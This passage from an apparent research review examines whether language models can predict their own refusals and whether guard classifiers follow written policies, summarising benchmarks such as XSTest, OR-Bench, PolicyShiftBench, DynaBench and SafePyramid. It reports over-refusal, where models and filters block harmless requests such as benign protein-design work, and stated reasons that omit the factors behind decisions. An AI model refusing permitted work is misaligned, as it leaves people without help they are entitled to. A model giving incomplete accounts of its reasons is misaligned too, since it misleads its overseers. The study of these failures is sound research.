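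The scoring also rewards refusal. Every testable rule, whatever its type, predicted that the model would refuse every request in the harmful set, and all 14,072 recorded mismatches came from that set. A model that refused everything would therefore have scored close to 1 regardless of its self-description. This probably raised the score of o4-mini, which also refused every request in one set of harmless requests. Some of those refusals may have come from Microsoft's content filter, because Mittal counted the filter's blocks as refusals by the model.

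Some of the "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism and one for a lease on a house in New Jersey. Models that helped broke the rules they had stated for "religious proselytizing" and "unauthorized legal advice", but most people would want them to help. The comparison between models is also uneven. In the copyright category, GPT-4.1 got a perfect score on 10 requests, while the other models were tested on a larger set that included reworded requests, which models refuse much less often.

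Mittal chose DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge on the grounds that it was "external to the four models", but it was one of the four. This is less of a problem because a second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 86.7% of its classifications. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores may not apply to current models.

The closest test of newer models used an easier task. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, showed models specific requests, asked whether they would refuse, and then sent the same requests in new conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behaviour correctly 95.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 88.9% and the older Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. But the models' responses to most of the requests were easy to predict. On requests that GPT-5.2 refused between 20% and 40% of the time, its predictions were right in 66% of cases, about as often as if it had always predicted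 that it would answer. It gave 80% of its wrong predictions the highest possible confidence. A user who asked GPT-5.2 whether it would discuss spacing doses might get a confident answer that was little better than a guess.

Examples of what a model has refused and answered can be a better guide to its refusals than the model's own account. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) needed questions that Claude Opus 5 would sometimes refuse, all asking for a harsh opinion about some kind of institution. Opus 5 wrote 40 that it expected to refuse, and 9 passed a check of whether it did. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had seen examples of questions that Opus 5 had refused and answered, also wrote 40, and 28 passed. These are small samples of one narrow kind of question, but they suggest that a log of refusals may be more useful to an auditor than asking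 the model what it would refuse.

Asking a model can reveal many of the subjects it avoids. Tulu-3 is useful for testing this because researchers know which topics its developers trained it to refuse. According to *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), asking for a list recovered 77% of those topics, and an automated search recovered 83%. But a list of topics only names categories. Someone who learned that a model avoids "illegal drugs" would still not know whether it treats questions about buying drugs differently from questions about spacing doses.

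How a model labels a text doesn't determine whether it will refuse to discuss that text. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a study of political censorship in language models, three models refused 20.6% of the items that they had themselves labelled as not mobilising people for collective action.

Users can also look for a rule in the refusal itself, though older models' refusals revealed very little. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of the 144 refusals it collected in which GPT-4o gave no reason were identical. Newer models give more varied explanations, but these may be incomplete. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found that models' stated reasons sometimes left out factors that changed their decisions, although it studied decisions about whether to check for safety problems, not whether to refuse.

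### Testing with similar requests

Researchers often look for the boundary between what a model refuses and what it answers by sending similar requests that deserve different responses. For the rule about drugs, a pair might be "How long should I wait between doses?" and "Where can I buy some tonight?" A model that refuses both may be reacting to the subject of drugs. A model that refuses only the question about buying behaves as the rule requires, at least for this pair.

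*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest as the first benchmark dedicated to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench later extended the approach to 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of 1,319.

XSTest has become too easy to reveal much about current models. The six models that Jordan tested in August 2026 refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of its safe prompts. On the hard part of OR-Bench, refusal rates ranged from 6.2% for Claude Opus 5 to 32.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

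Those figures cover only refusals the models wrote. Anthropic's classifiers blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench prompts sent to Opus 5, so nearly three quarters of the refusals on that test came from the filter. Jordan could tell the filter's refusals from the model's by the codes developers receive, but a user who sees only that a request failed could easily mistake the filter's limits for the model's.

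Weidener and colleagues ran into this problem with a more tightly controlled test. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set used the same task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a protein that was a toxin or came from an organism under the strictest controls. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals for the human proteins rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, while refusals in the most dangerous group were already at 100%. The researchers could show that the newer version blocked more legitimate work without blocking any more requests in that group. They could not show whether Anthropic had changed the model or a filter, and they describe their results as measurements of the whole service.

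Testing finds some sensible patterns in what models refuse. Jordan took 265 requests that models sometimes refused, all for something usable such as instructions or a script, and replaced each with a request to explain the same topic. The models consistently answered 263 of the replacements. This looks much like the line in OpenAI's Model Spec between an overview and actionable steps.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) found another pattern in 24 models, which on average refused 3.1% of requests for help gaining power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to take power for oneself. Refusal rates followed this order in all 24 models. But a user could not cite this tendency as a rule, since the models refused only about a quarter of the requests to take power for oneself.

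### Refusals that change when the request does not

Other refusal patterns match no rule a developer would want to write down. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on harmless OR-Bench prompts, with and without an introduction that placed the work at a supreme court. In German, the introduction raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of prompts on sexual topics from 6% to 59%, although courts have obvious reasons to deal with sexual offences. Refusals by Gemma 4 E4B, a newer model, rose from 2% to 7%. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked larger models to write fallacious arguments and found that framing affected them too. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 tended to refuse the same items, but their refusals depended mainly on how the prompt framed the task rather than on the claim it concerned.

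A model that rarely refuses can still be inconsistent in this way. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) sent models about 10,000 harmless prompts, many of them paraphrases of one another. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7%. The researchers compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts the same model had accepted. By their measure, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were seriously inconsistent with what it had accepted, versus 0.4% of Qwen's. The measure is open to question because it rises as the wording of two prompts diverges, and prompts worded more differently may not mean quite the same thing.

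Language can matter even more than wording. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about groups of people in English and none in Swahili. Which languages are treated more strictly depends on the model. Martorell and colleagues tested eight languages and found large differences within each model, but these largely cancelled out when averaged across models.

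Refusals in the same study also depended on who was asking. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of a refusal roughly doubled for requests about power. Nationality mattered less. Swapping the countries of the user and the person affected, for example between the United States and China, changed average refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B refused more often when a prompt stated the user's race than when the user's dialect implied it.

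Even the identical request can get different responses. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, at several temperatures. For each prompt, Larsen calculated:

stability = number of responses with the most common label ÷ 20

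The judge model labelled each response a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. At temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most probable token, 5% to 12% still did. Tiny differences in how chips carry out arithmetic could explain some of this, and inconsistent labelling by the judge model certainly explains some.

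Jordan checked larger models by taking harmless questions they had refused and asking them four more times. Opus 5 sometimes refused and sometimes answered 10% of these questions, GPT-5.6 Sol 2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 15%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because a looser way of counting disputed responses gave between 22% and 35% for every model tested.

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnicity and migration. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 identical attempts at temperature 0. At that rate, an auditor who asked once would have a 70% chance of seeing no refusal, and one who asked five times would have a 17% chance. Claude Opus 4.1 refused all 15 times on Anthropic's website and never through the programming interface. The next version of each model no longer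 refused, and the researchers knew of no public documentation of the change. A record of what a model refuses therefore needs to include the date, the model version and the means of access.

### Looking inside the network

Anthropic's linear probe calculates its score from activations, the numbers inside a model. Researchers can also use activations to study refusal, by comparing the ones for requests a model refuses with the ones for requests it answers. If the two groups differ consistently, the difference defines a direction, and researchers can measure how far along it the activations for a new request lie.

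*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found that different kinds of refusal have different directions, whereas an influential early claim was that a single direction controls refusal. In experiments, however, these directions all act like the same control on how much the model refuses, and the choice of direction mainly affects how the model phrases its refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly found that "I don't know" and "I won't help" begin with a shared commitment to refuse, which the model then develops in different ways.

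Researchers can translate a direction into the words it makes more likely. In the small Gemma model studied in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the refusal direction produced "Regret", "Formal" and "Alas". In a Llama model, it produced "I", "Given" and "As". These opening words of a refusal show that the model is about to refuse, but they contain nothing about drugs, doses or exceptions.

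The reason for a refusal may lie elsewhere in the network. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages. Its internal signal for harm was almost unrelated to the direction that produced refusals. A model like this could detect that a request is harmful and still answer it, which may partly explain why refusals differ between languages.

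Meaning alone doesn't determine whether a model refuses. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) examined 13 cases in which a model refused a proposition in one form but not in another that committed the user to the same thing. The two forms stayed distinct in the model's activations, and when the researchers restored that difference, the refusal returned in 12 of the 13 cases.

These findings provide something like a measure of how close a model is to refusing, but they don't give outsiders a rule to read. With an open model, a researcher could check whether the question about doses scores closer to a question about buying drugs or to one about medicines, but they would have to think of the comparison themselves. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-6 or Claude because the developers keep the weights private.

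### Which of these faults a classifier shares

A guard classifier is also a neural network, so looking inside one would be no more likely to reveal a readable rule. Its verdicts can also change with wording that shouldn't matter. A possible example comes from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which asked models to make choices involving gains and losses. For Claude Opus 5.5, the service refused every time the choice concerned the model itself, even if the tokens at stake were worth nothing. The researchers suspected that the wording triggered a safety filter but couldn't investigate further because the refusal code came without a reason.

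A filter is not necessarily more accurate than the model it guards. Anthropic's filter blocked nearly three times as many of the harmless OR-Bench prompts as Opus 5 itself refused. The comparison slightly favours the model, because it did not have to answer prompts the filter had already blocked.

A classifier that only calculates a score has the advantage of consistency. It doesn't choose words at random, so it should return almost the same verdict each time someone repeats a request. A classifier that writes out its reasoning first can lose this advantage, because its reasoning may vary between attempts.

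Whether an auditor needs to ask a system for its own rules depends partly on the type of classifier. An auditor who has the policy for a policy-as-input classifier can work out the correct verdict before running a test. The policy is a weaker guide to a fixed-policy classifier, which can't describe what it learned.

Blocks by a classifier are at least easier to count. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate environments in text, recorded 3,696 blocked items across four Claude models, including 80% of all items for Claude Fable 5. In 99.4% of cases, the message mentioned restrictions on cyber content. The researchers could report how many items the restriction had affected and recalculate the models' scores without those items. But the message didn't identify which part of the cyber policy an item had broken, so they had little basis for arguing that a particular block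 was wrong.

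## Measuring how far verdicts depart from the policy

To measure how closely a classifier follows its written policy, testers need content whose correct verdict under that policy they already know. Counting the classifier's blocks isn't enough, because the count doesn't show how many of them the policy required. Many published accuracy figures for guard classifiers do come from tests on content with known verdicts, but a classifier can often score well on these tests without using the policy at all.

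Suppose the drugs charity tests its classifier on 100 messages. Ninety of them would get the same verdict under almost any policy, because they either ask for a dealer or have nothing to do with drugs. The other ten ask about doses and intervals, which the charity allows and many other services don't. A classifier that ignores the charity's policy and blocks every message about taking illegal drugs would still get 90 verdicts right. The 90% accuracy figure wouldn't show that all ten errors were on the messages for which the charity wrote its exception.

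### The paired score

A paired-policy test leaves out the easy messages. In a test with 100 questions about doses, the classifier judges each question twice, once under the charity's policy, which allows all of them, and once under the homework app's, which forbids all of them. The two verdicts on each question should therefore be opposite. A classifier that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times, so it gets 100 of the 200 verdicts right, or 50%, but never gets both verdicts in a pair right.

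| Classifier | Verdicts right | Pairs right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the policy | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Follows the policy on half the messages and ignores it on the rest | 75% | 50% |
| Has a 90% chance of being right on each verdict, independently | 90% | 81% |

The two columns are connected by a simple equation:

pairs fully right − pairs fully wrong = (2 × verdicts right) − 1

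At 50% accuracy the right-hand side is zero, so the classifier gets as many pairs backwards as it gets right. Random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right and a quarter backwards, while a classifier that gives the same verdict whatever the policy says would get none right and none backwards. If accuracy is near 50% and the paired score is far below 25%, the classifier is ignoring the policy.

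For a formal definition, let y(x, p) be the correct verdict on content x under policy p, and v(x, p) the classifier's verdict, with 1 for "block" and 0 for "allow". Policies p and q form a pair for x if y(x, p) ≠ y(x, q). Then:

pair(x, p, q) = 1 if v(x, p) = y(x, p) and v(x, q) = y(x, q), otherwise 0

score(x) = sum of pair(x, p, q) over all pairs for x ÷ number of pairs for x

paired score = average of score(x) over all content with at least one pair

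If two policies allow a picture and three forbid it, there are six pairs of one policy that allows it and one that forbids it. A classifier that wrongly allows the picture under one of the three that forbid it gets four of the five verdicts right but only four of the six pairs. Averaging over content rather than pairs keeps a picture with many policies from counting more than a picture with two.

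### One image under several policies

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied this score to classifiers that judge images, calculating it separately for each image and type of risk. Their benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 test items made from 265 images. Each image appears with seven or eight prompts on average, and for all but three images the correct verdict is sometimes "block" and sometimes "allow".

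Three of the privacy policies treat the same images differently. A policy for sharing photos on social media allows clear faces and licence plates but blocks identity cards. A policy for street-view maps blocks all of these. A policy for a bank's identity checks blocks everything except identity documents and bank cards. Only the first policy therefore accepts a selfie, and only the third accepts a photo of a passport.

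Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each type of risk, and the classifier should block the image if it breaks any of them. To produce the correct verdicts, three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it contained a legible licence plate, and the majority answer counted. Software then applied each policy to those facts as a logical rule. A change of verdict can therefore be traced to a change in the policy, though one wrong fact can produce several wrong verdicts.

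These are average results, in percent, over the two halves of the benchmark:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Paired score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6 | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
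| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | Not reported |

Llama Guard 4 comes very close to the policy-ignoring classifier in the worked example. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 got fewer pairs right than random guessing would.

F1 can mislead as badly as accuracy. On one half of the benchmark, the small general model Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an F1 of 65.9%, better than GPT-5.4's 57.8%. But its accuracy was 50.0%, and its paired score was 2.0%, compared with 42.7% for GPT-5.4. A classifier that blocked every image would get nearly the same figures as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, because on a balanced test such a classifier has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which give an F1 of 67%.

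Larger models did better but were still unreliable. Qwen2.5-VL had a paired score of 27.4% with 72 billion parameters and 4.8% with 7 billion. Reasoning raised another Qwen model's score from 18.6% to 29.8%, but increased the time per image from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds.

PolicyShiftGuard, the researchers' own classifier, did best because they trained it on pairs. They showed it the same image under a permissive and a strict policy, and penalised it unless its "unsafe" score was higher under the strict one by a set margin. Without that penalty, the larger version's F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%. The training targets almost exactly what the benchmark measures, and half the benchmark uses policies from the same family as the training data. On policies kept out of training, the larger version still got 70.4% of pairs right, while the smaller version got 50.5%, down from 79.0% on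 the familiar family.

Even a careful reader may not be able to get a perfect paired score. People matched the official labels on about 89% of items, so they would match both labels in about 79% of pairs if their mistakes were independent. Some of those mismatches are probably errors in the labels. The benchmark also covers only still images and tidy English policies, so it can't show how a classifier handles a question about doses, where the difficulty is working out what the person wants.

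Some evidence on text comes from Zentropi, a company that sells a competing classifier. Its *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) lists "steerability" scores, which are meant to show how faithfully a model follows a customer's criteria. GPT-5.4 scores highest (0.777), followed by Zentropi's own CoPE-B-S1 (0.766), the general open model gpt-oss-120b (0.724), a rival product called Jev (0.622), Claude Opus 4.6 (0.516) and Llama Guard 4 (0.045). In its October announcement, Zentropi attributes CoPE-B-S1's gain over the previous CoPE model to training on more areas of safety.

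Zentropi designed the measure, chose the models to compare and had a product to promote, and neither announcement gives the formula. A customer can use the numbers to rank these six models but not to predict what share of verdicts will be right. The result for Llama Guard 4 is more convincing than the rest, because Song and colleagues found much the same with images and had no stake in CoPE. Llama Guard 4 accepts a description of each category, but in both tests changing the text made very little difference to its verdicts.

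### Rules that have nothing to do with harm

Another way to test whether a classifier uses its policy is to write rules that nobody could guess. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) did this in *DynaGuard* with rules for customer service chatbots, such as offering no discounts or accepting returns only within 60 days. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with language models, and combined these into 40,000 different policies. They used this collection, called DynaBench, to train a classifier, DynaGuard.

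The separate test set is much smaller, with 543 conversations. Each comes with a policy whose rules don't occur in the training data, and the classifier has to decide whether the chatbot broke any of them. Half the policies have ten rules or more, and the longest has 91. Some policies are stricter than the usual harm taxonomies, and others allow things that a classifier might flag by default, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. Some rules require counting, such as one under which the chatbot must transfer users to a person once they have said "representative" four times.

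The table compares F1 scores on this test with scores on HarmBench, a test of conventional harms:

| Model | DynaBench | HarmBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LlamaGuard3 | 13.1% | 84.2% |
| WildGuard | 20.9% | 86.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 38.2% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% | 83.6% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 73.1% | 87.0% |

LlamaGuard3 and WildGuard did well when the rules matched common ideas of harm and very badly when they didn't. An operator choosing between them and GPT-4o-mini could not tell from HarmBench results which one could enforce the operator's own policy.

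The 13.1% figure needs careful interpretation, because Meta built LlamaGuard3 to recognise harms and the researchers had to present each policy to it as one extra category called "Policy Violations". The model's failure to enforce a limit on discounts doesn't prove that it would fail on a new rule about drugs. Zhang and colleagues also object that many DynaBench rules, such as a ban on emojis, test whether a model can check general instructions rather than whether it can apply a safety policy.

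The labels look sound, but the evidence is limited because people reviewed only 25 of the 543 test conversations. They agreed with the official label on 24. The design also differs from a paired-policy test because it varies the content instead of the policy. For each policy, Hoover and colleagues produced conversations that broke it and conversations that complied. A classifier might get some verdicts right by learning what a rule-breaking chatbot usually sounds like.

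### Deleting the rule that a message breaks

A more direct check is to remove the rule that should have decided the case. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took content that broke at least one rule in a policy and deleted only the rules it broke. The correct verdict then changes from "unsafe" to "safe". In the homework app's policy, this would mean deleting the ban on help with using drugs and keeping the ban on help with buying them. The question about doses should then pass.

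DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model half its size, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard had beaten every other model in the DynaBench table, so a high score for enforcing custom policies doesn't guarantee that a model's verdicts depend on the relevant rule.

DynaGuard's verdicts evidently depend on whether it receives a list of rules, but much less on which rules are in the list. When the researchers deleted the whole policy, all three models called almost everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6%.

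Li and colleagues also changed the order of the rules, which shouldn't alter any verdict because the policy still means the same thing. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B lost about three points without reasoning and none with it. GuardReasoner-3B, another specialised classifier, improved from 60.7% to 67.1%, but this is also a problem because it means the order affected its verdicts. An operator who alphabetised a policy's rules could change who gets blocked.

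The 36% and 82% may include violations that a model missed from the start, in which case a model that seldom flags anything gets credit for still calling the content safe after the deletion. Qwen3-4B without reasoning had an F1 of only 26.9% under the full policy, so its 64% could be largely due to this. The comparison between DynaGuard and the reasoning version is more reliable because their F1 scores were close, at 56.6% and 55.1%. The test also assumes that no remaining rule covers the content. If a policy bans both "help with using drugs" and "medical advice", the question about doses should stay blocked after the first rule is deleted.

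Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training had "eroded" DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies, but their results don't establish that. DynaGuard comes from a different and larger Qwen model, which they didn't test in its original form, and Hoover and colleagues found that DynaGuard's training improved that model's score on DynaBench. Li and colleagues also treat DynaGuard as a classifier that doesn't reason, although it has an optional reasoning mode. Part of the gap may come from comparing a model that reasons with one that doesn't. They were also arguing for their own classifier.

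### Finding every broken rule

The policies in these tests are mostly lists of separate rules, but real policies also have exceptions and rules that apply only in certain circumstances. SafePyramid tests models on policies of this kind at three levels of difficulty, and the models have to name every rule that a conversation broke. Zhang and colleagues generated 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, with about 13 exchanges each, in ten areas such as privacy, fraud and specialised advice. Each conversation has three policies, and all the policies together contain 61,699 different rules.

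At the first level, the average policy has 16 rules that a reader can check one by one. The chatbot has broken five or six of them. About half of the 16 are distractors, which share the conversation's topic but don't apply to anything in it.

The second level adds exceptions and conditions, which brings the average to 29 rules. In one conversation about privacy, the chatbot gives advice on using a person's social media posts without making clear that this is not legal advice, which would normally break a rule. But the user has an urgent deadline, which triggers an exception that waives the disclaimer and instead requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until a lawyer has cleared it. The chatbot doesn't do this, so it breaks the exception rather than the original rule.

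The third level has 33 rules on average, written with made-up concepts that the policy defines. A model can't rely on prior knowledge of privacy or fraud and has to learn the concepts from the text.

Zhang and colleagues ran the test in two ways. In one, the model received the whole policy and had to list every broken rule. In the other, it judged one rule at a time, and the researchers had already gathered the exceptions and conditions that affected that rule. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the model found exactly the right set:

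| Model | Whole policy: simple rules | Whole policy: exceptions | Whole policy: invented concepts | One rule at a time: simple rules | One rule at a time: exceptions | One rule at a time: invented concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
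| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B | – | – | – | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard-8B | – | – | – | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The guard classifiers did far worse than the general models once the policy had exceptions. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI built to read policies, found the right set in more than a third of cases with simple rules, but in only one in fifty with exceptions. DynaGuard almost never succeeded, even with one rule at a time.

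The right-hand columns suggest that exceptions are only part of the difficulty. When the researchers gathered the relevant text in advance, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard rose from 2.0% to 42.3% on policies with exceptions, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better on these policies than on simple rules. The classifiers can apply an exception reasonably often when it appears next to the rule it modifies, but seldom when they have to find the connection among 29 rules.

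Some of GPT-5.5's decline also comes from the greater number of rules it has to get right. If its errors on different rules were independent, getting 54.0% of sets exactly right at the first level would imply that it judged about 96% of individual rules correctly. The 35.3% at the second level also implies about 96%, because there are nearly twice as many rules. Only the third level, at about 94%, shows a clear loss. The same calculation for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard gives 94%, 87% and 83%, so exceptions substantially reduce its accuracy on individual rules. Even the 87% is less impressive than it sounds, since a model that reported no violations would judge about 78% of the second-level rules correctly.

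A measure that gives partial credit shows the same contrast. Zhang and colleagues divide the number of rules a model wrongly listed or left out by the number of rules that appear in either its list or the correct one:

disagreement = (wrongly listed + left out) ÷ rules in either list

Between the first and second levels, disagreement rose from 10.3% to 15.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 18.0% to 52.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard.

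The labels limit how high any model could score. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and other language models decided by majority vote which rules each conversation broke. Experts who reviewed a random sample agreed with these decisions more than 90% of the time, and the researchers removed the cases the experts disputed. If 1% of the labels on individual rules are still wrong, a perfect reader would match the official set of broken rules in only about 85% of first-level cases and 72% of third-level cases. There is no human score, so nobody knows how far below those figures a trained moderator would fall.

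The scores also leave out the 7.9% of cases that GPT-5.5 declined to judge when it received the whole policy. An operator couldn't leave those cases out, because a filter that returns no verdict still has to let the message through or stop it.

### From test scores to blocked messages

Most filters only need to decide whether to block. If a chatbot's answer breaks six rules, a filter that detects any one of the violations will block it. Harmless messages are easier to get wrong, because a false alarm on any rule is enough to block them. SafePyramid can't measure how often these false alarms happen, because its conversations contain so many violations that a filter that blocked everything would get an excellent block-or-allow score.

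The exact set of broken rules matters more when somebody has to explain the decision. If the homework app blocks a question about doses and tells the user that the question broke the rule on buying drugs, the verdict is right under the app's policy, but the user cannot make a relevant objection. A paired-policy test would count that verdict as correct, and SafePyramid would count it as an error. OpenAI's own multi-policy test of gpt-oss-safeguard falls between the two, because it requires a correct verdict on each policy but not on each rule.

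Researchers and language models wrote nearly all the policies in these tests, which affects the scores in two opposite ways. Hoover and colleagues filtered out unclear policies, and Zhang and colleagues discarded disputed cases. Real policies contain unclear rules, and classifiers probably make mistakes on them that these tests would miss. But a real policy also usually resembles the policies of other companies, so a classifier that falls back on common ideas of harm will agree with it most of the time. The same classifier would do worse on a test that deliberately reverses those ideas. The scores are therefore a poor estimate of how many verdicts a typical service gets wrong. They are more informative about the unusual parts of a policy, such as the charity's permission to discuss doses.

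The tests also don't produce a consistent ranking. Zentropi places gpt-oss-120b well above Claude Opus 4.6. In SafePyramid, Claude Opus 4.7 is far ahead of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which OpenAI made from gpt-oss-120b. The models are not identical, so the results don't contradict each other, but an operator shouldn't assume that the best model on one test will do well on another.

OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest general models in these results. The best current models would probably score higher, especially on long policies, because more reasoning helped GPT-5.5 most at the two harder levels. Those gains are less relevant to filters that check every message, because Zhang and colleagues tested each general model at its highest reasoning setting, which would be too slow and expensive for most products. At Zentropi's listed prices,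 GPT-5.4 costs 250 times as much per token as CoPE-B-S1.

A practical lesson from SafePyramid is to give a classifier fewer rules at a time. For the most accurate results from CoPE-B-S1, Zentropi similarly suggests rechecking uncertain decisions one policy at a time before taking a sensitive action. Rechecking takes more computation and won't catch mistakes the classifier made with high confidence.

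Operators can also run a paired-policy test on their own rules. The charity could collect 100 messages that its exception covers, write a second version of the policy without the exception, and run the classifier on both. If the classifier got 80 of the 100 pairs right, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. With 20 pairs, the margin would be about 18 points, too wide to distinguish a good classifier from a mediocre one.

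The charity should also count the two kinds of failure separately, because the paired score combines them. A classifier that blocks a question despite the exception turns away someone the charity wants to help. A classifier that allows the question under both versions does the charity no harm today, but it would keep allowing the question if the charity withdrew the exception. The two counts can differ considerably, as they did for SingGuard, which handled new permissions much better than new prohibitions.

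## Why verdicts depart from the text, and whether stated reasons reveal it

A paired-policy test can show that a classifier departs from its policy, but not why. The cause matters to an operator because it determines what might help. Clearer wording is a sensible remedy when a policy can be read two ways, but it won't fix a verdict that depends on a random number used in training.

### Wording that supports two verdicts

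The homework app's policy forbids help with using a controlled drug but doesn't settle whether the app may explain a fentanyl test strip. Careful readers can disagree on this, and neither verdict clearly departs from the text.

He et al. measured how often language models disagree when applying the same rule. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and asked five open models whether chatbot answers from 1,000 real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest on more than half of the conversations. One of the rules with the most disagreement required answers to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". The models disagreed about it more than 85% of the time.

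A pancake recipe indicates no desire about humanity, so one model might decide that it complies with that rule and another that it fails. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about what to do when a rule doesn't apply. Most content rules are less vague and cause less trouble in unrelated conversations. For example, a recipe obviously complies with a ban on helping people buy drugs.

The researchers then took the five most disputed rules, used all 5,000 conversations in their test set, and told every model which of 12 methods of interpretation to follow. They adapted these methods from the principles lawyers use to read statutes. Under a narrow method, a rule covers only what its words expressly say, so explaining a test strip would not count as help with "using" a drug. Under a broad method, checking a drug might count as a step in using it. The models disagreed most, or nearly most,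 when they received no method. Many methods reduced disagreement about a rule on making few assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

When not told how to interpret rules, all five models tended to read them broadly. He et al. selected conversations where the broad and narrow methods gave opposite verdicts, then checked which one matched the model's ordinary verdict. A model may therefore apply a narrow prohibition more widely than the operator intended, although reading an exception broadly would make it prohibit less.

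In a second experiment, the researchers changed the rules. One language model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations under each wording with all 12 methods in turn. The measure of disagreement was entropy:

disagreement = −(sum of p × log p over the possible verdicts)

Here p is the share of the 12 interpretations that gave a particular verdict. The result is 0 if all 12 verdicts are the same and, with base-2 logarithms, 0.41 if one differs. The table shows averages over the 5,000 test conversations, which were not used in the rewriting.

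| Original rule | Revised rule | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Discourage and oppose" torture and slavery | "Not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "Respect" privacy, property and other rights | "Not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "Respect" freedom of thought and expression | Contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| "Minimize overall threats to humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
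| "Minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions, but all 12 interpretations came from one model, so different models or people might still disagree. Some of the improvement comes from the revised rules requiring less. A pancake recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule but clearly satisfies the new one. The revised rules about humanity are no easier to apply to a recipe than the old ones, and the model may have started giving nearly every answer the same verdict.

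Most of the seven people who reviewed these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But He and colleagues acknowledge that greater agreement doesn't guarantee that a rule does what its writers intended. An operator who rewrites a drug rule this way still has to check that the verdict the interpretations agree on is the right one.

### Rules that change each other's effect

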